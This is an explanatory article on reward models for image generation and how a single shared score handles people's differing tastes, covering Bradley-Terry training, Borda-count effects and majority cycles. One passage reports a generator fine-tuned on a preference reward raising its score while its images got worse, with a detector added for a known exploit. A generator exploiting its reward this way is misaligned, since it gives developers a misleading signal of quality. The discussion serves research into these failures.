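# Reward models for image generation when people's tastes differ

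## Image generators, reward models and pairwise choices

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written prompt. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and FLUX.2 are well-known examples. Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each of several dozen steps until an image remains. The prompt guides every step. The models learn to do this from large collections of captioned images. Because the starting noise is random, one prompt can produce many different images.

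A reward model is a network, separate from the generator, that takes an image and its prompt and returns a number as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers need one because captioned images teach a generator which pictures go with which words, but not which pictures people want. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the faults that remain after ordinary training: wrong numbers of objects, attributes attached to the wrong thing, distorted or duplicated limbs, styles far from mainstream taste, and harmful content. People spot these faults at a glance, but paying them to look at every image a generator produces during training would be too expensive.

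Older automatic measures were a poor substitute. The usual one, Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of a whole set of generated images with those of real ones, so it cannot score a single image. Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by hand and checked which automatic measures reproduced the ranking. The rank correlation was 0.09 for Fréchet Inception Distance and 1.00 for their own reward model. The 1.00 warrants caution because they compared only six generators and did the human ranking themselves. The two correlations also came from different prompts. On the prompts used for Fréchet Inception Distance, the reward model's correlation was 0.77, still far above 0.09.

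### What the score is for

The simplest use is ranking. The generator makes several candidates for a prompt $c$, and the software keeps the one with the highest reward $r(x,c)$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n} r(x_i, c)$$

Xu and colleagues picked the best of 64 images this way. The method works with any generator, but it multiplies the computation needed by the number of candidates.

Fine-tuning avoids that cost by changing the generator itself, so that its first attempt scores well. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give the usual objective:

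$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\, r(x,c) \; - \; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the generator under training and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the original generator. The KL term measures how far $p_\theta$ has drifted from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Researchers commonly use reinforcement learning to maximize this objective. Xu and colleagues used a more direct method, passing the gradient of the reward back into the generator through one late denoising step. They chose a late step because, in a 40-step process, the scores distinguished good images from bad ones only from about step 30.

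The score can also filter training data. In *CRAFT* (2026), a generator makes images for 10,000 prompts and for rewritten versions of them, and three existing scorers select which images go into its own fine-tuning set. In *EditReward* (2025), which covers image editing, the reward model scored 46,000 examples at about a quarter of a second each, and fine-tuning on the best 20,000 gave better results than fine-tuning on all of them.

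In each case, users don't see an image with a low score, or the generator stops making images like it, so it matters a good deal whose judgement the score reflects.

### From a choice to a score

The training data consists of pairwise comparisons, each recording one person's choice between two images made for the same prompt. Training turns many of these comparisons into a scoring function in a few steps.

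1. Developers collect prompts, preferably ones that real users wrote. Xu and colleagues took 10,000 from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts and images.
2. They gather two or more images for each prompt. ImageReward's dataset has four to nine.
3. A person picks the better image of a pair. Some projects ask for a ranking instead, which breaks up into pairs: a ranking of $k$ images without ties contains $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons. Xu and colleagues ended with 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts.
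4. An image-text encoder converts each image and its prompt into lists of numbers. The encoder arrives already trained on captioned images, so it has a fair idea of what a picture shows and whether a text fits it.
5. A small network on top of the encoder, or in some models a plain similarity measure, reduces those lists to one number, the score $r(x,c)$.
6. A loss function compares the two scores with the person's choice, and training adjusts the network to make that loss smaller.

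The link between scores and choices in the last step is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule that statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. It sets the probability of choosing one image over another to the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_1,c) - r(x_2,c)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x_1,c) - r(x_2,c))}}$$

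If two images have the same score, a person has a 50% chance of choosing each one. A score gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a person chooses the higher-scoring image, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Because the predictions depend only on score differences, adding ten points to every image for a prompt doesn't change them, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own.

Write $x_w$ for the image that the person chose and $x_l$ for the one that lost. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

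$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big)$$

Suppose image A scores one point above image B. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with an adjustment nearly three times as large. When many people vote on this one pair, the adjustments balance once the predicted probability of picking A equals A's share of the votes. If 73% of people pick A, the gap therefore settles at one point.

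### The scorers, from 2023 to the present

The best-known scorers are population rewards: reward models that give an image the same score whoever is looking.

The early reward models for image generation date from 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest. *Human Preference Score* (2023), or HPS, is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, an encoder that places images and texts in a common space. It was trained on users' picks among two to four images, and its score is 100 times the cosine similarity between image and prompt. ImageReward adds a small network on top of BLIP, another encoder of that generation. PickScore also uses CLIP and is trained on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices by users of a web application who typed their own prompts. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) kept the CLIP design and enlarged the dataset. When Su and colleagues tested ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 on counting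 and spatial relations, all three were near chance on several tests.

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a language model that also takes images as input, and added high-quality photographs to the comparisons to set the top of the scale. HPSv3 predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each image's score (this $\sigma$ is a number, not the logistic function) and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both images' distributions. A wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50%, which reduces the effect of doubtful labels. The latest version, *HPSv3++* (2026), adjusts its score to the generator's capability and to how far reinforcement learning has progressed but, like HPSv3, doesn't account for who is viewing the image.

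A single number can hide why an image scored well, so some scorers rate several qualities separately. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), which gives separate scores for aesthetics, detail quality, semantic alignment (whether the image matches the prompt) and overall impression. The user names a quality, the system expands it into words such as "light", "color" and "clarity", and the network attends to the parts of the prompt that relate to those words. The paper criticises earlier scorers for neglecting the diversity of human tastes, but MPS separates the qualities of images rather than the tastes of different people. Three annotators judged each pair of images, the dataset keeps their average, and everyone who asks for an image's aesthetics score gets the same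 one.

Current practice follows the 2023 recipe at a larger scale. Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where visitors vote blind between two generators' images, trained a Bradley-Terry reward on about 5 million of those votes. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned generators with this reward, with PickScore as the alternative. When they used the preference score alone, it kept rising while the images stopped improving and then got worse. The best preference-only checkpoint of FLUX.2 won 51% of comparisons with the original generator, as scored by an automatic judge. They then added checklist questions about the prompt's requirements and cancelled the preference reward where a detector found a known exploit. The final version won 66%. On the live leaderboard, where people vote, it gained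 69 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original.

| Scorer | Encoder | Size of the preference data | Who chose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS (2023) | CLIP | about 25,000 choices | users | Ma and colleagues |
| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP | 136,892 pairs | hired annotators | Xu and colleagues |
| PickScore (2023) | CLIP | about 584,000 pairs | users | Ma and colleagues |
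| HPS v2 (2023) | CLIP | 798,090 choices | annotators | *Human Preference Score v2* |
| MPS (2024) | CLIP | 918,315 pairs | three annotators per pair | Zhang and colleagues |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million pairs | annotators and Midjourney users | Ma and colleagues |
| Arena reward (2026) | Qwen3.6-27B | about 5 million votes | leaderboard visitors | Ban and colleagues |

Larger training datasets have improved reward models less than one might expect on at least one older test. The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model picks the same image as the person. On ImageReward's test set, Su and colleagues measured 65.1% for ImageReward and 66.8% for HPSv3, which was trained on many times more comparisons. The gain may be small partly because HPSv3 was trained on other annotators' choices and mostly newer images. But two annotators of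 the ImageReward dataset agreed only about 65% of the time, so disagreement between annotators probably explains part of the remaining error.

### Why two votes on the same pair differ

Votes can conflict for three different reasons. One is that a voter clicked the wrong image, misread the prompt or was not paying attention. Such mistaken votes carry no information about what the voter likes, so removing them improves a dataset.

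Another is a near-tie, where the voter finds the two images about equally good and might well choose the other one tomorrow. A probability close to 50% correctly describes this person's state of mind.

The remaining reason is a difference of taste. One person likes saturated colours and glossy light, another finds them vulgar, and each would make the same choice again next week. A divided judgement is a pair on which people reliably choose differently from one another, and heterogeneity means stable differences in taste between people.

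The 73-to-27 split could have several explanations. All hundred voters might mildly prefer A, and each would choose it 73 times out of 100. Or 73 of them might always choose A and 27 always choose B. Or nearly everyone might prefer A, but many voted carelessly. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the vote counts, so its minimum is at a gap of 1 in all three cases. Asking the same people again would distinguish the first case from the second, which one vote per person cannot do.

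The builders of these datasets mostly treat disagreement as error. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters before training. Zhang and colleagues disqualified annotators whose trial answers often differed from the majority's. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 annotators judge each pair and used it for training only if confidence in the shared verdict exceeded 95%. The Midjourney labels, which are users' own selections, did not go through this process. *HPSv3++* goes further by having two automatic judges review every human label and removing the label if both disagree with it. This rule, which the paper calls conservative, cut the aesthetic comparisons by 29%, from about 164,000 to 117,000. One of the two judges is HPSv3, so an existing population reward helped decide which human votes counted as mistakes.

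Such filters are useful because annotators who click at random add no information. But a test of agreement with the majority cannot distinguish careless annotators from attentive ones with a consistent minority taste, so it removes both. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) criticize most preference datasets more generally for treating variation between users as noise and averaging it away. They describe the resulting scorers, including MPS, as "user-agnostic".

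The assumption behind all this fits in one line. For every person $u$,

$$P(u \text{ chooses } x_1 \text{ over } x_2 \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_1,c) - r(x_2,c)\big)$$

The person appears only on the left-hand side of the equation. Each image has one score for everybody, so two people with opposite tastes get the same prediction on every pair, and any difference between them counts as chance.

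## What one shared score does with divided judgements

Take two images made for the same prompt, one warm-toned and one cool. Group A makes up 60% of the voters, and its members pick the warm image 90% of the time. Group B makes up the other 40%, and its members pick the warm image 10% of the time. The dataset contains the votes but doesn't record who belongs to which group. With many votes, the warm image's share settles at

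$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

A Bradley-Terry model reproduces this share with a score gap equal to its log-odds, $\ln(0.58/0.42) \approx 0.32$. Fitting the model to each group separately would give a gap of $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ for group A and $-2.2$ for group B. The shared gap is about a seventh the size of either group's gap, and it has the wrong sign for group B.

The fitted gap would also be 0.32 in a population without groups, where every voter finds the two images nearly equal and picks the warm one 58% of the time.

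| Voters | Pick the warm image | Their own score gap | Prediction from the shared score | Choices the shared score gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (60%) | 90% | 2.2 | 58% | 90% |
| Group B (40%) | 10% | −2.2 | 58% | 10% |
| Both groups pooled | 58% | 0.32 | 58% | 58% |
| Everyone leans slightly to warm | 58% | 0.32 | 58% | 58% |

### What pooling loses

The loss depends only on the vote counts, so the two populations get the same score, which doesn't show that one of them is split into groups. In the population that leans slightly to warm, no model could exceed 58% pairwise accuracy, but in the divided population, a model that knew each voter's group would be right 90% of the time. A developer who measures 58% can't tell from that figure which kind of population produced the votes.

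The strength of each group's preference is also lost. One might hope that the shared gap is at least the average of the two groups' gaps, but that average is $0.6 \times 2.2 - 0.4 \times 2.2 = 0.44$, which would predict a 61% share instead of 58%. The logistic function is steep near zero and flattens out towards 0% and 100%, so averaging probabilities gives a different answer from averaging the two groups' gaps, $d_A$ and $d_B$:

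$$0.6\,\sigma(d_A) + 0.4\,\sigma(d_B) \;\neq\; \sigma(0.6\,d_A + 0.4\,d_B)$$

The same effect can also reverse which image is favoured. Suppose group B's dislike of the warm image grows, moving its gap from −2.2 to −4, while group A stays the same. Group B's members now pick the warm image about 2% of the time. The pooled share falls only from 58% to 55%, and the fitted gap of 0.19 still favours the warm image, but the average gap is now −0.28, which favours the cool one. However strong group B's dislike became, the pooled share would never fall below 54%, because group A's votes for the warm image alone make up 54% of all votes.

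Adding a third, even warmer image shows that the pooled curve also has the wrong shape. From the warm image to this one, each group's score changes by as much as it does from the cool image to the warm one (2.2 for group A, −2.2 for group B). The new image beats the warm one with 58% of the votes. It beats the cool one with 60%, since nearly all of group A and almost nobody in group B picks it. In a Bradley-Terry model the gaps add up, so two steps of 0.32 imply 66%. No set of scores matches all three shares. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit predicts 56%, 56% and 62%. However warm an image gets, its share against the cool one never exceeds 60%, the size of group A, while a logistic curve would continue towards 100%.

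This kind of misfit suggests that the voters differ, but it doesn't identify the groups. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out that without the annotators' identities, infinitely many mixtures of tastes fit the same vote shares. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning for language models, cites a similar result for pairwise choices. A better loss function can't recover information missing from the dataset, but repeated votes from the same people can help to tell groups apart.

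So far, strength has meant how consistently people choose, which can differ from how much they care. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover people's average liking from pairwise votes. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a vote but is not an input to the reward model, such as the voter's identity. Their proof needs only two alternatives, the first of which everyone values at 0. In one population, half the people value the second at 3 and half at −1, which averages to 1. In another, the halves value it at 1 and −3, which averages to −1. If people always vote for what they value more, both populations split 50-50, even though the second alternative is better on average in one and worse in the other.

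One example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training the chatbot on customers' votes makes it mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little reading but seriously harms the students who need the money.

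### From 58% of the votes to all of the images

A gap of 0.32 is a modest lead, and it accurately predicts the vote. Problems arise when software picks the highest-scoring image.

Suppose a generator makes warm and cool images equally often, and the images are otherwise equally good. With best-of-$n$ selection, the user gets a cool image only if all $n$ candidates are cool, which happens with probability $1/2^n$. That is about 6% with four candidates and practically zero with the 64 that Xu and colleagues used. Any lead, even 0.01, would produce the same result. In practice candidates differ in other ways, so a cool image still wins if its other qualities put it more than 0.32 points ahead of the warm ones.

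Fine-tuning does the same thing more permanently. If the cool image's score is set to 0 and a fraction $q$ of the generator's output is warm images, the average reward is $0.32q$. Each extra percentage point of warm images raises the average by the same amount, whether the generator makes 58% or 98% warm images, so without a penalty the optimum is 100%. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) state the general result for language models, which is that maximizing the reward alone leaves only the highest-scoring response, even if the underlying vote was 51 to 49.

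The KL term in the usual fine-tuning objective limits this. The best solution multiplies the original generator's odds of a warm image by a factor that depends on the penalty's strength, $\beta$:

$$\frac{p(\text{warm})}{p(\text{cool})} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{warm})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{cool})} \times e^{0.32/\beta}$$

If the original generator makes warm images half the time, $\beta = 1$ gives 58% warm images, the same as the vote. With $\beta = 0.1$ it's 96%, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it's 99.8%. The original generator's proportions also affect the result. If it made 80% warm images, $\beta = 1$ would give 85%. Xiao and colleagues show that this bias from the original generator remains even when the reward model represents the voters perfectly. They replace the KL term with one that rewards variety, which makes the output proportions match the Bradley-Terry probabilities. In their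 tests on two language models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%.

Matching the vote keeps some cool images in the output, but it doesn't give people what they want. If each person gets a random image that is warm 58% of the time, they get the one they would have picked only 51% of the time. Giving everyone the warm image raises that to 58%, and giving each group its own favourite would raise it to 90%.

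Fine-tuned image generators do lose variety in practice. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, describe generators that converge on a narrow range of high-scoring images after reinforcement learning, often with a smooth and glossy look. They blame biases in the reward model, which scores such images higher than people would. Their finding isn't direct evidence about divided votes, but a generator that overused a majority preference would probably produce output that looks much the same.

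Discarding the losing image may often be a small loss to each viewer, because a person who prefers one option may still find the other acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge written answers as acceptable or not, with three answers per prompt and three judges for each. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so picking a single winner discarded an answer that most judges accepted. However, the participants accepted 65% of all answers, and independent random acceptances at that rate would produce a similar figure, about 80%. The result still shows that a forced choice between two options can make the loser look less acceptable than it is.

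### Majorities that run in a circle

In the 60/40 example, the shared score at least puts the majority's favourite first. With three images, even that can be impossible. Suppose three equal-sized groups rank a photograph, a painting and a drawing as follows, and always vote by their rankings.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of voters | Photograph | Painting | Drawing |
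| Another third | Painting | Drawing | Photograph |
| The last third | Drawing | Photograph | Painting |

Two thirds of the voters prefer the photograph to the painting, two thirds prefer the painting to the drawing, and two thirds prefer the drawing to the photograph. A score that agreed with all three majorities would have to satisfy

$$r(\text{photograph}) > r(\text{painting}) > r(\text{drawing}) > r(\text{photograph})$$

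which no numbers can do. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three images the same score, because each wins half of its votes overall. It therefore predicts 50% on every pair, although each pair has a two-to-one majority.

The circle in this example arises even though each voter has a consistent ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same point about preference data for language models, and proposes learning the probability of each choice directly instead of deriving it from a score. Ramon Llull described such circles in the Middle Ages, and Condorcet later formalized them as the voting paradox, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) recounts. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no such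 circle, and three voters are enough to create one.

Representing circular preferences makes a model harder to fit. The Bradley-Terry likelihood is concave in the scores, so an algorithm that improves the fit step by step can't get stuck short of the best one. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that no parametric model with this concavity can produce a circle. Their alternative gives each item several scores and takes a majority vote among them. With three scores per item it can produce circles of any length.

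The loss of a minority's preferences is a stronger objection to a shared score than circles are, because it requires only two groups that disagree about one pair. If all voters follow fixed rankings, a circle needs at least three different rankings, none of them held by a majority. A 60/40 split between two rankings can't produce one, because the larger group wins every pair. The proofs also establish only that circles are possible, not how common they are among generated images.

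### Pooled votes rank images by Borda count

If a shared score can't always follow the majority, what does it follow? Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks alternatives by their Borda count, a voting rule from eighteenth-century France. In an election under this rule, a candidate gets a point from each voter for every rival whom that voter ranks lower. The equivalent for pairwise votes is an image's average share against all the images in the set, with a share of one half against itself:

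$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of images and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of voters who choose $a$ over $b$. The reason lies in the loss function. At its minimum, the wins that the model predicts for an image add up to the wins that it actually had:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

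The left-hand side increases with the image's own score, so an image with more total wins must have a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and scores that can take any value.

An example from their appendix shows how this can go against the majority. They use abstract alternatives, but one can think of a striking image, a pleasant one and a plain one. For the striking image, 60% of people have a value of 10 and the rest have 0. The pleasant image is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others. The plain image is worth 2 to everyone. Each person votes for the image that they value more, which gives these shares:

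| Image | Against striking | Against pleasant | Against plain | Borda count | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking | 50% | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 6.0 |
| Pleasant | 40% | 50% | 90% | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| Plain | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.33 | 2.0 |

The striking image beats both of the others and has by far the highest average value. The pleasant image still gets the top score, because its large win over the plain one counts for more than its loss to the striking one. A fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts that the striking image would win only 46% of comparisons with the pleasant one, when it actually wins 60%. Without the plain image in the set, the striking one would come first. The ranking of two images can therefore depend on which third image the developers included.

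In this example the score favours an image that few people dislike over one that most people love, and a simulation in the same paper gave a similar result. Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered a range of alternatives from 0 to 1, each with an average value equal to its number. Below 0.8, everyone agrees on the value. From 0.8 upwards, an alternative is worth double its number in half of the comparisons and nothing in the other half. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average values. By that count, a divisive alternative with an average value of 0.9 ranks level with an uncontroversial one worth 0.4. This is probably the most relevant result here for image generation, where a distinctive style may well delight some people and repel others. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not call the effect simply bad, since giving more weight to the people with the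 most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who love the striking image pretended to prefer the plain one to the pleasant one, the pleasant image's share against the plain one would fall from 90% to 30%. Its Borda count would drop to 0.40, and the striking image would win. Hired annotators have little to gain from this, but people who care which styles a generator produces might benefit.

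Real image datasets don't meet the theorem's assumptions. They have two or a few images per prompt and few votes on each pair, and the network has to generalise from one prompt to another. With only two images for a prompt, the Borda winner is the majority's choice. The theorem is best read as describing what pooled training tends towards.

### Unanimous and split votes in trained reward models

The calculations so far assume many votes on the pair being compared, so a 58% share produces a small gap. The shared score may not have this advantage in practice, because a trained reward model mostly scores new images, which have no votes. The model would have to predict from their content alone that people will disagree.

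In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the team that built MPS) tested whether reward models for text do this. They obtained every annotator's individual judgement for two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. After setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference, they found diverging preferences on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

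The researchers also read samples of these pairs to find out why people disagreed. Length was the most common reason, a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Mistakes in the responses, which annotators might miss or weigh differently, were a factor in 14% and 24%. A pair could have several causes. Three of the researchers assigned the causes by judgement, and they agreed only moderately. Still, it seems reasonable on these figures to conclude, as the paper does, that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and not annotation errors.

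For the main test, they trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset and checked 500 held-out pairs. The measure was the probability that the model gave to whichever response it scored higher. Ideally this would be high where annotators agreed and close to 50% where they were split. The MultiPref results were:

| Held-out pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every annotator's label |
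|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 79% | 67% |
| Annotators disagreed | 80% | 66% |
| Some strongly preferred each response | 82% | 69% |

The first column is not very surprising, because training on the majority's choice discards the minority's votes before the model gets them. The second column is more troubling, because keeping every vote made the models less confident by about the same amount on agreed and disputed pairs. This is probably because both kinds of pairs have much the same features, such as one response being longer than the other, and the network learns how people judge those features on average.

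Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a small score gap could at least signal disagreement. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, with 0.44 to 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 to 0.49 on HelpSteer2. Models that predicted a spread of rewards for each response did better but were still weak detectors, with 0.62 on MultiPref and up to 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Language models acting as automatic judges also failed to detect disagreement, and picked a winner about as often on disputed pairs as on agreed ones.

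All of this concerns text, and length has no obvious counterpart in images. But Bradley-Terry image scorers use the same loss, and developers often train them on majority labels or on pairs filtered for agreement. There is little reason to expect them to detect a divisive image any better.

### When a single score is right

Despite these losses, a shared score does well at the task it is trained for, which is predicting votes. If the next voter is a random member of the population and nothing else is known about them, the best prediction is a 58% chance that they choose the warm image. A model that accounted for groups A and B would give the same number if it had no information about who was voting. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best models with a spread were better at detecting disputes than Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels, but both picked the preferred response 66%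 of the time on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2.

A shared score is also right for each individual when disagreement is mostly noise. If everyone slightly prefers the warm image, separate scores for each person would only fit random variation in a few votes. Pooling helps here because a thousand people with one vote each can produce a reliable score, even though one vote is very weak evidence of a person's taste. Disagreement about many of the faults that ImageReward was built to catch is probably mostly noise. Few people want a portrait with a duplicated arm, so a vote for one is more likely to be a mistake than a preference.

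Siththaranjan and colleagues give a precise version of this defence. They model each person's liking for an image as the population's average plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent from one image to the next and follow the same distribution for every image, then under a mild technical condition the shared score ranks the images by their average liking. The deviations can be large, as long as they are unrelated to what the images look like.

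The 60/40 example breaks this condition. Group A's members like warm images more than average and cool ones less, and group B's members do the opposite, so a person's deviation on one image predicts their deviation on the other. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses colour filters to build an artificial dataset of this kind. More votes from the same mixture of people would make the estimate of 58% more precise, but the prediction for group B would still be wrong nine times out of ten.

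## How much people disagree about generated images

The damage a shared score does depends on how often people really disagree, as groups A and B do about the warm image. Researchers can't tell this from vote shares alone, so they have to compare different people's votes, as well as the same person's votes at two different times.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the chance that two people pick the same image from a pair. If a share $P$ of people pick the first image, two people drawn at random agree with probability

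$$P^2 + (1-P)^2$$

For the warm and cool images, with $P = 0.58$, this is 51%, about what two coin tosses would give.

Asking the same person twice adds the missing information. Let $p_u$ be the probability that person $u$ picks the first image. If remembering the first vote doesn't influence the second, the gap between the two kinds of agreement depends only on how much $p_u$ varies from person to person:

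$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_u)$$

This separates the two populations that a shared score can't tell apart.

| Population | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier vote |
|---|---|---|
| Groups A and B, 60/40 | 51% | 82% |
| Everyone leans slightly to warm | 51% | 51% |

A third measure corrects for chance. Two raters who each call 90% of images harmless, entirely at random, still agree 82% of the time. The usual correction compares the observed agreement $A_o$ with the agreement $A_e$ that chance would produce:

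$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

The result is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When people choose between two images in random positions, $A_e$ is 50%, so a raw agreement of 65% becomes 0.30.

### Agreement among ImageReward's annotators

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on a separate set of 778 image pairs from 40 prompts. Two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers agreed 71.2%. After correction for chance, these figures are 0.31 and 0.42. The 71.2% figure has a spread of 11 points either way, so it is weak evidence that the researchers agree more often than the annotators.

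An average agreement rate of 65.3% could mean that every pair splits people 78 to 22, or that people are unanimous on 31% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. A scorer that always picked the majority's favourite would match an individual's choice 78% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second. The best possible accuracy for a population reward on these pairs is therefore between 65% and 78%, and the agreement rate alone can't narrow that range.

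### Pick-a-Pic, and models that beat people

Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, comes from a web application in which people write their own prompts (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023). A user sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and repeats this until the user changes the prompt. The researchers collected 968,965 judgements from 6,394 users. They trained PickScore on a filtered version with 583,747 judgements from 4,375 users, an average of about 133 each.

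Every judgement has an anonymous user identifier, so researchers can study one person's choices. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), for example, fitted separate rewards to the 631 users with the most pairs. But users write their own prompts, so two people rarely judge the same images, and the dataset allows few direct comparisons between people.

As a human benchmark, Kirstain et al. had their own friends and colleagues, whom they call experts, judge other users' image pairs. The experts scored 68.0% for agreement with the users' choices, and PickScore scored 70.5%. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 65.3% for ImageReward's annotators, because the scoring allows for ties. A judge gets half a point when only one of the two, judge or user, declares a tie, so someone who always answers "tie" gets at least 50%. The random baseline was 56.8%. On a scale where random choice scores 0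 and perfect agreement scores 1, the experts score 0.26 and PickScore 0.32, close to the 0.31 for ImageReward's annotators.

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance "superhuman". The test set has only 500 pairs, however, so each figure has a standard error of around two points, and the lead of 2.5 points could be luck. (The paper's much smaller error figure covers only differences between three training runs.)

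Even if PickScore's lead over the experts is real, it would be less impressive than it sounds, because the experts didn't know what the user had in mind. Someone who types "a castle at night" may be picturing a ruin or a fairy-tale palace, and will choose the image closer to that. PickScore lacks this information too, so some of its errors and some of the experts' errors have nothing to do with taste.

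The model also has a statistical advantage over people. Suppose that in every pair, 78% of people prefer the same image. A person who answers according to their own taste matches a random stranger about 66% of the time, because either of them may be in the minority. A model that always picks the majority's favourite matches the stranger 78% of the time, without any information about the stranger. So when a model predicts strangers' choices better than other people do, this is evidence that people differ or are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the model has captured anyone's individual taste.

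### Unsure or divided?

Kirstain and colleagues tried showing raters two images without a tie option and four images without one before settling on two images with a tie option. Raters agreed most when they could declare a tie. Some apparent disagreement may therefore come from forcing people to choose between images they like about equally.

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that people are often unsure which generated images they prefer. The researchers trained two reward models on different kinds of feedback, let each select images, and asked people which selection they preferred. 49.5% of the votes were "unsure", and the rest split almost evenly, with 25.6% for one model's images and 24.9% for the other's. If the unsure people had been forced to choose and had chosen at random, the population would have looked evenly divided. The share of unsure votes depended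 on the question. It was 31% for which image was more distorted, 64% for which was more visually compelling and 99% for which was funnier. Both images were a reward model's favourites, so they may have been closer in quality than a typical pair.

People's choices can also vary with what they need the image for. Collins and colleagues used training ratings from people who judged each image for a particular purpose, such as a phone background, a T-shirt or a slide presentation. They note that the same user may want a photorealistic owl for a presentation and a less realistic one for a fun T-shirt. This person would appear inconsistent in a dataset that doesn't record the purpose.

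### Datasets that keep individuals apart

To study taste directly, researchers need several people to judge the same images and a record of who gave each rating. Maerten and colleagues built PAMELA for this, with about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images by around 200 people. Each image has about 15 raters, and each person rated 365 images on average. The images include 3,100 photographic ones, with subjects such as food, architecture and film scenes, and 1,977 in artistic styles. To limit visible faults, the researchers made them with two generators from 2025, FLUX.2 and Nano Banana.

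Raters saw one image at a time and moved a slider between "bad" and "excellent". Any two ratings by the same person can serve as a comparison, even if the images come from different prompts. A harsh rater gives both images lower scores, which doesn't affect their order. But a tiny difference on the slider counts as a preference even if it is random. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs that a person had rated nearly the same, the accuracy of their personalized predictor rose to almost 80%. Less noise probably explains part of that rise, but large differences in rating are also easier to predict.

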